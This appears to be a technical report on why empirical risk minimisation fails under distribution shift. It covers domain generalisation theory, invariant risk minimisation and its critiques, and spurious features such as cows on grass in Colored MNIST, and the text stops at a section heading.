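# Why empirical risk minimisation fails under distribution shift, and what meta-learning, adversarial learning and subnetwork selection have done about it

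## Empirical risk minimisation, distribution shift and domain generalisation

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the usual way to train a machine-learning model. It chooses, from a set of possible models, the one with the lowest average error on the training data. This is statistically sound when the training data and the data the model is later used on come from the same source, but often they do not. For example, a classifier trained on scans from one hospital may be used in another with different machines and patients, where its accuracy drops. This mismatch between training data and data in use is called distribution shift.

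This report focuses on three families of the many remedies researchers have tried. Meta-learning simulates the shift during training, typically by holding out some of the data sources and testing the model on them. Adversarial learning trains the model against an adversary, such as a second network trained to predict which source an example came from. Subnetwork selection keeps only some of a network's weights or neurons, in the hope of removing the unreliable part of what it learned. All the methods below are centralised, meaning that one trainer has access to all the data, whereas in federated learning the data stay with their owners.

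### Risk and empirical risk

Suppose a model $f$ takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and returns a prediction $f(x)$ of a label $y$, such as "cow". A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how bad the prediction is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Neural networks usually train on a smoother substitute, the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. The risk of $f$ is its expected loss on data from a stated distribution $P$:

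$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

With the 0-or-1 loss this is just the error rate. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody has all of $P$. The trainer has $n$ examples, and the average loss over them is the empirical risk:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

ERM picks the model that minimises $\hat{R}(f)$. The hope is that this model also comes close to minimising the true risk (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021, *Dive into Deep Learning*).

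For a single model fixed in advance, the hope is easy to justify. If the examples are independent draws from $P$, each one is like the toss of a coin that comes up "error" with probability $R_P(f)$, and the share of errors settles near that probability. Hoeffding's inequality makes this precise: the chance that the share is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Training, however, picks the model after looking at the data, and among many candidates a few will look good by luck. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets out the standard repair for a finite class $\mathcal{H}$ of candidates, which is to add up the chances of failure over all of them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class satisfies

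$$|R_P(f) - \hat{R}(f)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 candidate classifiers, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.023. With 95% confidence, then, a classifier that errs on 5% of the training examples errs on at most 7.3% of fresh ones. The classifier with the fewest training errors is also at most 4.6 points worse on fresh examples than the best of the thousand, because training error can understate the former's error rate by up to 2.3 points and overstate the latter's by up to 2.3. The number of candidates has little effect because only its logarithm enters the bound, so a million candidates would raise the gap only to 0.030. Cutting the data to 100 examples would raise it to 0.23.

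A neural network has real-valued weights, so its class of candidates is infinite and the formula does not apply directly. Versions exist for infinite classes, but Zhao notes that the classical ones are often vacuous for modern networks, which can have far more weights than training examples and still do well on fresh data. Why they do well is an open question, but it concerns fresh data from the same distribution, so answering it would not solve the problem of distribution shift.

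### When the data come from somewhere else

Suppose the model is applied to data from a second distribution, $Q$. Its risk is now $R_Q(f)$, whereas the bound above concerns $R_P(f)$. More training examples from $P$ narrow the gap between $\hat{R}(f)$ and $R_P(f)$, but they need not narrow the gap between $R_P(f)$ and $R_Q(f)$. The model may still do well if $Q$ resembles $P$ in the relevant respects, but the bound does not guarantee it.

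No learning method can be guaranteed to do well on the test distribution $Q$ without some assumption that ties $Q$ to the training distribution $P$. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs and the two labels are then swapped while the pictures stay the same. The training data are identical whether or not the swap is coming, so no method could do well in both cases.

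Theorists therefore classify shifts by what stays the same. The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as $P(x)P(y \mid x)$ or as $P(y)P(x \mid y)$, and in each of the usual kinds of shift, one of these factors stays fixed or is allowed to change.

In *covariate shift*, the inputs change while $P(y \mid x)$, the rule from input to label, stays the same. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat looks quite different from a photographed one, but its correct label is still "cat".

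In *label shift*, the frequency of the labels, $P(y)$, changes while $P(x \mid y)$ does not, as when a disease becomes more common but produces the same symptoms. A model trained before the increase will diagnose the disease too rarely.

In *concept shift* the rule $P(y \mid x)$ itself changes. The same fizzy drink is a "soda" in one part of the United States and a "pop" in another, so a model that learned the word in one region gives wrong answers in the next, with nothing in the picture to warn it. (Usage varies. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, also use the term for the arrival of classes that were absent from training, such as a fox shown to a model that knows only cats and dogs.)

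In *subpopulation shift*, the data consist of several groups, all present in training, but their proportions change between training and test. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports a model that identifies land use from satellite images with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas but 32.8% in Africa. If the model is used only in Africa, the test distribution consists entirely of a group on which it does badly.

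Real cases can be messier than these definitions. Zhang and colleagues recall a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have achieved low risk on $P$ by separating the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol, without learning anything about the disease. Zhang and colleagues call this extreme covariate shift and think conventional methods are unlikely to correct it.

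### Domains and the worst case

A domain, or environment, is one source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera or one style of drawing. In *domain generalisation*, the trainer has labelled data from several domains and must produce a model for a new one without any data from it. *Domain adaptation* is easier because the trainer also has some data from the new domain, usually without labels. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) and *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) both distinguish the two tasks this way.

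Even unlabelled data make a large practical difference. Given scans from the new hospital without diagnoses, a trainer can fit a second classifier to tell old scans from new ones, use its output to estimate the ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$, and weight each old example by that ratio. Old scans that resemble the new hospital's then count for more. If the rule from scan to diagnosis is the same in both places, and the old data cover the kinds of scan the new hospital produces, the weighted average loss estimates $R_Q(f)$. This is impossible in domain generalisation, because the trainer does not yet have any scans from the new hospital and can only study how the training domains differ from one another.

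Koh and colleagues describe domain generalisation and subpopulation shift with one formula. They write the training distribution as a mixture of domains, $P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d$, and the test distribution as a mixture of the same form with different weights. The domains in the test mixture all have positive weight in training under subpopulation shift, and zero weight in training under domain generalisation.

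What should a model aim for across domains? Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, state the goal as a worst case:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R_e(f).$$

Here $R_e(f)$ is the risk in domain $e$, and $\mathcal{E}$ contains every domain in which the model might have to work, seen or unseen. OOD stands for out-of-distribution and describes data from a distribution other than the training one. The definition uses the maximum because a good average can hide one bad domain. For example, a diagnostic model with an error rate of 2% in nine hospitals and 40% in a tenth has an average error rate of only 5.8%, but a worst case of 40%.

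The trainer cannot compute the maximum over $\mathcal{E}$, since some of the domains are unseen, and must also decide which domains belong in the set. Zhao points out that a set that is too large includes domains with arbitrary labels, which makes the goal impossible. A set that is too narrow may leave out the shift that occurs. Some work uses average error instead of the worst case. For domain generalisation, Koh and colleagues typically measure the average error over the unseen domains, and they keep the maximum for subpopulation shift. Wang and colleagues describe a line of theory that treats domains as random draws and averages over them.

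ERM in its usual form ignores domains, pooling and shuffling all the examples. Arjovsky and colleagues regard this as throwing away evidence, citing MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets would contain similar blends of writers. This mixing brings the two distributions closer together but erases the record of what changes from writer to writer and what does not.

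### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The standard example in this field is a thought experiment from Arjovsky and colleagues, in which a network learns to tell cows from camels. Most cow pictures show green pasture, and most camel pictures show desert. The network reaches low training error but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel".

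The shape of the animal is an *invariant feature* because its relation to the label is the same in every domain considered. More precisely, features $\Phi(x)$ are invariant if the expected label given those features, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)]$, is the same in all the domains. The background is a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A cow on grass is a *bias-aligned* example because it follows the spurious correlation, and a cow on sand is a *bias-conflicting* one.

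A spurious feature can still be predictive. Suppose 80% of the cows stand on grass in pictures from one country and 90% in pictures from another. With equal numbers from each, the rule "grass means cow" finds 85% of the cows in the pooled data, so ERM will tend to use it. Only a comparison of the two countries reveals that the background is spurious, because the strength of its link with the label changes while that of the animal's shape does not. If the figure were 90% in both, grass would look like an invariant feature, and nothing in the data could correct the mistake, because invariance is always relative to the domains collected.

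The example also shows why the kinds of shift can be hard to tell apart in practice. Given the whole image, the move to the beach is a covariate shift, since a cow on sand is still a cow. But for a network that depends on the background, it is something like a concept shift, because sand used to indicate a camel and may now indicate a cow.

Backgrounds are large and easy to detect, which may partly explain why a network relies on them when the animal's shape would work better. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) models this difference in a synthetic version of the problem, where each "picture" is two blocks of numbers, one for the animal and one for the background. Both blocks carry a signal of the same form, but the animal block is a hundred times smaller in scale.

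### The test sets

Experiments on distribution shift repeatedly use the same few datasets. Some of the shifts are artificial, which makes the cause of a failure easy to isolate, but Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to an artificial shift may not carry over to natural ones. The datasets also differ in what changes between domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, whose DomainBed software runs many methods under the same conditions, observe that the domain changes the relation between image and label in Colored MNIST, but mainly changes how the images look in the other datasets they use.

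- **Colored MNIST**: handwritten digits in red or green, which the model must sort into 0–4 and 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, and the colour agrees with the label in 80% and 90% of cases in the two training domains but in only 10% at test.
- **Waterbirds**: photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on artificially swapped backgrounds of water or land, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model handles worst.
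- **PACS**: the same kinds of object in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.
- **VLCS**: photographs from four older research collections (VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09), each of which counts as a domain.
- **OfficeHome**: everyday objects in art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs.
- **TerraIncognita**: wild animals photographed by automatic cameras at four fixed locations, with a new location at test.
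- **DomainNet**: a larger set with six styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches.
- **WILDS**: ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications, among them tumour detection in tissue slides from five hospitals, animal recognition across 323 camera traps, and the satellite images mentioned above.

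## Why the lowest training error can be the wrong target

Suppose the trainer has unlimited examples from the training distribution $P$ and an optimiser that always finds the best model. ERM then returns the model with the lowest true risk on $P$, and sampling error is no longer a concern. The model's risk on the distribution where people use it, $Q$, can still be high, because

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + [R_Q(f) - R_P(f)].$$

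The sampling bounds in the previous section do not cover the bracketed term, which for a given model does not depend on the number of training examples. ERM also ignores this term when choosing between models, so it selects a model with a risk of 0.15 on $P$ and 0.90 on $Q$ over one with a risk of 0.25 on both. These figures come from the Colored MNIST example, worked out below.

### A bound on the gap

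The classic attempt to bound the bracket comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For classifiers with two possible labels, drawn from a class $\mathcal{H}$, and the 0-or-1 loss, they proved that

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

The joint error $\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} [R_P(h) + R_Q(h)]$ is the lowest total error that any one model in the class can achieve on $P$ and $Q$. If it is large, no model in the class does well on both distributions, and training on $P$ is unlikely to find a good model for $Q$.

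The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how differently the inputs of $P$ and $Q$ look to the models in the class. Half of it is the largest gap, over all pairs of models $g$ and $h$, between how often the two disagree on $P$ and how often they disagree on $Q$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} = \sup_{g,\,h \in \mathcal{H}} \big|\Pr_P[g(x) \ne h(x)] - \Pr_Q[g(x) \ne h(x)]\big|.$$

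If two models agree on nearly every scan from the old hospital but disagree on half the scans from the new one, the divergence is large, and the old scans give almost no evidence about which model to use in the new hospital.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model that attains $\lambda$. Whenever $f$ is wrong on an example from $Q$, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $R_Q(f) \le R_Q(h^*) + \Pr_Q[f \ne h^*]$. The rate of disagreement on $Q$ exceeds the rate on $P$ by at most half the divergence. Whenever $f$ and $h^*$ disagree on an example from $P$, one of them is wrong, so $\Pr_P[f \ne h^*] \le R_P(f) + R_P(h^*)$. Combining these three inequalities gives the result.

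The earlier example of cats and dogs with swapped labels shows why the bound needs $\lambda$. The pictures are the same before and after the swap, so the divergence is zero. But any model with error $r$ before the swap has error $1-r$ after it, so $\lambda$ is 1. A classifier that was perfect before the swap is wrong every time afterwards, as the bound allows.

A trainer with unlabelled inputs from both distributions can estimate the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues show that a simpler version of it follows directly from the error of a classifier trained to tell the two sets of inputs apart. (Adversarial methods, covered later, build on this by learning features on which such a classifier fails.) The estimate has its own sampling error, which adds

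$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d \log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

to the bound, where $m'$ is the number of unlabelled examples from each distribution and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. Even for a class with a VC dimension of only 10, with 10,000 examples from each side and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 0.57, which is worse than guessing before any other term is counted. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from $Q$, and in domain generalisation the trainer has no data from $Q$ at all.

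Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) tested the bound in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. They used ERM to train about 12,000 networks on PACS, VLCS and RotatedMNIST, a set of handwritten digits rotated by different angles. They varied settings such as the learning rate at random, then measured each of the bound's terms on domains held out of training. Where the bound was loose, the cause was the divergence, not $\lambda$. A single classifier using the networks' learned features could do well on both the training and held-out domains, but images from the two were still easy to tell apart by those features.

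A classifier can stay accurate on a new domain even when the divergence between the old and new domains is as large as it can be. Suppose a vertical line separates two classes of points on a plane, and the new domain contains the same points moved straight up, far enough that a horizontal line separates old from new perfectly. This separation makes the divergence maximal, but the vertical line still classifies every new point correctly.

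A loose bound could still be useful if it ranked models in the right order. Vedantam and colleagues found that this bound, though correct, ranked them poorly. They used rank correlations, where 1 means that a measure puts the models in the same order as their true error on the new domain. The part of the bound that needs no new labels, source error plus divergence, reached 0.15 at best. With $\lambda$ included, the bound reached about 0.5. Error on held-out data from the training domains reached 0.71. The best single measure, at 0.73, was the average uncertainty of the network's predictions on unlabelled images from the new domain, though it has no comparable theory behind it.

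### Why every method needs an assumption

No theorem could remove $\lambda$ without putting some other assumption in its place. Take any learning method for two labels, train it on data from $P$, and call the resulting model $f$. Let $Q$ have the same inputs as $P$, but label each input $x$ with the opposite of $f(x)$. The model is wrong on every example from $Q$, although some other rule would be right on all of them. The training data contained no information about the labels in $Q$.

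Randomising does not solve the problem. A classifier's error rates under any labelling and its exact reverse add up to 1, so the learner's expected error is at least a half under one of the two labellings. Unlabelled data from $Q$ do not help either, because the inputs are the same under both labellings.

The argument holds even if the labelling rule stays the same. Suppose all the training pictures are photographs and all the new ones are cartoons. Two rules can agree on every photograph but disagree on every cartoon, and either could be the true one. This is pure covariate shift, yet a learner cannot do well on the cartoons under both rules. Arjovsky and colleagues likewise write that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a model to generalise beyond the inputs its training domains cover.

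Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied which assumptions about the two distributions a learner needs in order to succeed. Having a good assumption may not make the problem cheap, though. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found cases where the two distributions are very closely related, a small class contains a perfect model for the new one, and the number of examples required still grows without limit as the input space gets larger. (In some settings most of these can be unlabelled examples from the new distribution, which are often much cheaper.)

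This doesn't make learning under shift hopeless, because real shifts aren't chosen to reverse a particular model's answers. But every method has to assume some link between the domains. ERM in effect assumes that whatever predicts the label best in the pooled data will also do so in new domains.

### Colored MNIST in numbers

Colored MNIST is designed to make ERM fail. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that recognises every digit perfectly matches the label only 75% of the time in every domain. The colours are based on the labels after these errors are introduced, so a model that uses only colour does better than that in training.

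| Domain | Accuracy of the colour rule | Accuracy of the shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 90% | 75% |
| Second training domain | 80% | 75% |
| Both, pooled equally | 85% | 75% |
| Test domain | 10% | 75% |

Colour and shape point to different labels on 32.5% of the pooled training images, and colour is right on about 65% of those. To minimise training error, as ERM does, a classifier must therefore follow the colour on every image, and shape can affect only its confidence. In the test domain, colour and shape conflict on 70% of the images, and colour is right on fewer than 4% of those.

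Training for the worst of the training domains instead of the average does not help either. The colour rule's worst training accuracy is 80%, still better than the shape rule's 75%. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, minimising the highest risk among the training domains amounts to minimising some weighted average of their risks. Any weighted average of 90% and 80% is at least 80%, so the colour rule still beats the shape rule. The worst case over *all* the domains in which the model might be used would favour shape, but the trainer cannot compute it.

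In the original experiment, the network trained with ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test domain, well below the 50% expected from guessing. No general rule could score above 85% in training, so the network must also have memorised some of the noisy labels. A network given the same digits in grey scored 73.0% in the test domain. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test domain with no instruction to ignore colour.

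### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses the fact that the two training domains disagree about colour. Given a colour, the best estimate of the chance that the matching label is correct is 90% in one domain and 80% in the other. Given a shape, it is 75% in both. IRM therefore looks for features $\Phi(x)$ on which one and the same classifier $w$ is optimal in every training domain:

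$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R_e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training domains. Shape satisfies the constraint and colour does not, so the method should keep shape even though its training error is higher.

The idea has its roots in the study of causes. In a simple example from Arjovsky and colleagues, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

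$$X_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

The best linear prediction of $Y$ from both inputs gives $X_1$ a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. The weight on $X_2$ is 0.91 in a domain with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and 0.95 in one with $\sigma^2 = 20$, so ERM relies almost entirely on the effect, $X_2$, rather than the cause, $X_1$. If something then sets $X_2$ to a million, the prediction is off by nearly a million. A prediction from $X_1$ alone has a weight of 1 in every domain, and changing $X_2$ doesn't affect it.

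The constrained problem is hard to solve, since checking each constraint means training another classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty and call the result IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda_{\text{IRM}} \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right].$$

$\Phi(x)$ is now the network's final score, and $w$ is a single number fixed at 1. The gradient measures whether scaling all the scores slightly up or down would lower the loss in a given domain. If it would, the scores are not optimal there.

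In Colored MNIST, the colour-only score that minimises cross-entropy on the pooled data corresponds to 85% confidence. That is too low for the 90% domain and too high for the 80% domain, so the gradients are about −0.087 and +0.087. The shape-only score corresponds to 75% confidence, which is right in both domains, so its gradients are zero. But the colour score's penalty, the sum of the two squared gradients, is only 0.015, while its loss summed over the two domains is 0.28 lower than the shape score's. Even in this simple comparison, the weight $\lambda_{\text{IRM}}$ has to exceed about 19 before the shape score has the lower total objective.

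In practice the penalty weight was far larger: according to *Fishr* (2021), the original experiment used a weight of about 91,000, switched on after 190 warm-up steps, with settings taken from a random search of 50 trials. The result is sensitive to such choices. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) reports that the original version worked on Colored MNIST only when the penalty jumped at certain points in training, though it worked consistently once the network used batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values. Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that IRM's performance can fall sharply when the spurious correlation is strong.

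The penalty is also weaker than the principle, because it only tests whether rescaling would improve on $w$, while the principle requires that no classifier of any kind could do so in any domain. A network that outputs zero for every input has no penalty, because rescaling zero changes nothing. The loss term rules that case out, but Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether other non-invariant predictors could have both a low loss and a low penalty. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found that the practical method can miss natural invariances even on very simple problems modelled on IRM's own motivating examples, and can then do worse than ERM on new domains. In their variations on Colored MNIST, the failure was clearest when colour was the invariant feature.

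### Too few domains

The penalty is only an approximation, and a better one might fix these problems, but Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) raise objections in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that would still apply. In their model, each label $y = \pm 1$ produces two groups of hidden features. The invariant features have the same relation to the label in every domain. The $d_e$ *environmental* features have averages that depend on both the label and the domain. The learner sees only a mixture of the two groups, but has unlimited data from each of $E$ training domains.

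If the mixing is linear and there are more training domains than environmental features ($E > d_e$), then, barring degenerate cases, the solution of the full IRM problem uses only the invariant features and works in every domain. If the mixing is linear but $E \le d_e$, and the domains differ enough from one another, some predictor that relies on environmental features satisfies all of IRM's constraints and has a *lower* training risk than the best invariant predictor. IRM then selects the wrong model even if the optimiser finds the global minimum.

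IRM can fail because unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose that in one country grass is linked to the label "cow" with strength 1 and fences with strength 2, and that in another country the strengths are 2 and 1. Each feature alone is visibly unstable, but their sum has a strength of 3 in both countries. If both features are equally noisy, one classifier on the sum is optimal in both countries, so IRM cannot rule it out. That classifier fails in a third country where both links are reversed. In general, such a combination has to satisfy one equation per training domain and has one unknown per environmental feature, so a solution exists as long as there are at least as many environmental features as training domains.

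Colored MNIST meets this threshold, with two training domains and, loosely speaking, one environmental feature. More realistic image datasets probably do not. PACS, for example, provides three training domains once one style is held out, and styles of picture surely differ in more than three ways. Arjovsky and colleagues also proved a theorem in which the number of domains needed grows in line with the size of the features, but they were reassured by synthetic experiments in which two domains were often enough.

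When the mixing is non-linear, more domains may not help unless they nearly cover the range of possible environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball around each training domain in the space of environmental features, large enough to hold almost all of that domain's data. They then construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them, as ERM would. On the training data, this predictor is almost indistinguishable from the ideal invariant predictor, and its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as $d_e$ grows. In a new domain far enough from the old ones, nearly all the data fall outside the balls, so the predictor matches ERM there. If the environmental features in that domain are correlated strongly enough with the label in the opposite direction from training, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time, up to a small correction.

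The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. The next section discusses what training does find, which is a question about optimisation. Still, a near-zero IRM penalty does not guarantee that a model will work outside the training domains. The same constructions also make several related methods fail, including those that penalise differences in risk between the training domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that if the training domains did cover the range of possible environments, ERM could be expected to do just as well.

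### Hidden confounding

All of this assumes that an invariant predictor exists and is worth finding. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) question that assumption when there is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable $U$ that influences both the inputs and the label. Their example is predicting which households receive food stamps, where a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who gets the stamps. When the distribution of $U$ differs from state to state, the inputs, the labels and the relation between them can all shift at once, and the stable relation involves the unrecorded $U$.

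In a synthetic example of the danger, $Y$ rises with $X$ inside every domain, but the domains with higher values of $X$ have lower values of $Y$. A straight line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards, an instance of Simpson's paradox. IRM and two other methods designed for distribution shift failed in a similar way. Adding summary statistics of $X$ for each domain, such as its mean and spread, as inputs to the regression recovered the upward slope, because those statistics carry some information about $U$. Adding another input related to $U$ improved the predictions further, even though this input did not cause $Y$.

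This may explain an awkward result from Nastl and Hardt, who reported that on 16 real tabular datasets, models given every available input did better than models given only the causal ones, both on familiar data and on new domains. Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison with datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of prediction tasks in areas such as health and income. The table gives average accuracy on new domains. XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, and the neural network both use ordinary ERM.

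| Method | Causal inputs only | Also "arguably causal" inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

For the two ERM methods, most of the gain comes from the "arguably causal" inputs. Adding the remaining inputs raises XGBoost's score by 0.3 points and lowers the neural network's by half a point. The "causal" group was chosen conservatively, so part of the gap may come from real causes that were left out. IRM's low scores also warrant some caution, because each method's figure is an average over five random settings, without tuning.

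The case that hidden confounding is the *reason* is weaker. Reddy and colleagues derive a formula for the information that a prediction $\hat{Y}$ carries about the label when a confounder is at work:

$$I(Y; \hat{Y}) = I(\Phi(X); Y \mid E) - I(\Phi(X); Y \mid \hat{Y}).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and $E$ now stands for the domain. They conclude that a model should learn domain-specific relations as well as invariant ones. But the formula implies that features are exactly as informative in the pooled data as they are, on average, within single domains, which is not true in general. If a confounder reverses the effect of an input from one domain to the next, the input is informative within each domain but can be useless in the pooled data.

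Their measurements also have a problem, because they put the concept shift in the food-stamp data at 2.1, although nothing can carry more than one bit of information about a yes-or-no outcome. They also relied on suggestions from the language model GPT-4o to identify the confounders. The synthetic example does establish that confounding can make non-causal inputs useful and invariance a poor guide, but how often this happens in real data remains open.

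### Text shortcuts

IRM looks much better in some recent experiments on text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film plots. In one version, they inserted a marker word that matched the label in 70% of cases in one training domain, 90% in the other and none in the test domain. They created the link between shortcut and label in three ways: the label produced the shortcut, a hidden variable influenced both, or a biased selection of examples made the two correlate. A frozen language model, DistilBERT, turned each text into a list of numbers, and ERM and IRM each trained the same type of linear classifier on those numbers.

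IRM beat ERM on the test domain in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On the book reviews with the marker word, ERM scored 11.7% and IRM 67.2%. On data like the training data, where the shortcut still worked, IRM scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM. A more natural test used real online biographies, where the shortcut was the link between gender and profession. When that link was reversed, average accuracy across ten pairs of professions was 43% under ERM and 79% under IRM.

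The gain from invariant risk minimisation (IRM) nearly disappeared when the shortcut carried some meaning of its own. Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on film reviews with actors' names inserted, Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. With a moderate penalty, IRM raised overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten times stronger made the classifier much less sensitive to misleading names but lowered overall accuracy to 70.4%.

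These results are compatible with the objections above because the experiments meet IRM's conditions almost by design. They use one main shortcut, two domains that differ in its strength, and a linear classifier on fixed features. A later section describes how IRM can fail in large networks trained in full. The hidden variable also suits IRM, because its distribution and its effect on the label stay fixed and only the reliability of the shortcut it produces changes, so an invariant relation remains. Reddy and colleagues are worried about cases where the distribution of the hidden variable itself shifts.

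IRM also needs the shortcut to differ in strength between training domains. When Grunenwald and colleagues narrowed this difference between their two training domains, IRM's advantage tended to shrink. With no difference, IRM cannot detect the shortcut and reduces to ERM. They could set the difference because they knew what the shortcut was, but they note that earlier researchers who used naturally occurring genres of text as the domains found little benefit from IRM.

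## How gradient descent comes to rely on unreliable features

In Colored MNIST, ERM favours colour over shape because the wrong labels make colour the better predictor of the training labels. In pictures of cows and camels, the animal's shape always determines the label, so a model that used only shape would make no training errors. Networks trained on data like this often rely on the background anyway, so the cause must be how training selects among the many models that fit the data.

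Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples at each step.

### A task that should be easy

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for the simplest tasks on which ERM still goes wrong. They called a task "easy to learn" if it meets five conditions, each of which rules out a more obvious reason for failure:

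- The invariant features predict the label perfectly in every domain. (Colored MNIST breaks this condition.)
- The invariant features have the same distribution in every domain, so the test pictures don't suddenly show half-hidden cows.
- Within a class, the two kinds of feature are independent. Once you know that a picture shows a camel, the background tells you nothing more about the camel's exact shape.
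- In training, the spurious feature is a single number with two possible values, $+B$ and $-B$, like grass and sand.
- The model receives the invariant and spurious features as separate inputs and does not have to disentangle them.

The simplest such task has four points. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the invariant feature $x_{\text{inv}}$ equals $y$, and the spurious feature $x_{\text{sp}}$ equals $yB$ with probability $p$ and $-yB$ otherwise. With $p = 0.9$, this is a simplified version of the cow problem in which 90% of the animals stand on their usual background.

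A linear classifier fitted to this data predicts the sign of $w_{\text{inv}}x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}}x_{\text{sp}}$. An example's margin is this score multiplied by its label, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If a linear boundary can separate the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) approaches this classifier as the number of training steps goes to infinity.

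On the four points, the weights must satisfy

$$w_{\text{inv}} + B\,w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 \quad \text{and} \quad w_{\text{inv}} - B\,w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1.$$

The smallest solution is $w_{\text{inv}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{sp}} = 0$, so the classifier ignores the background. It would do so even if 99.9% of the cows stood on grass, because the solution depends on which points occur and not on how often.

This is puzzling because the same kind of classifier does fail on real images. Nagarajan and colleagues trained one to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 50,000 random features of each image plus one extra number for the background. The task meets all five conditions, but as they strengthened the link between background and label in training, accuracy fell steadily on test images where the link was reversed.

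### Geometric skew

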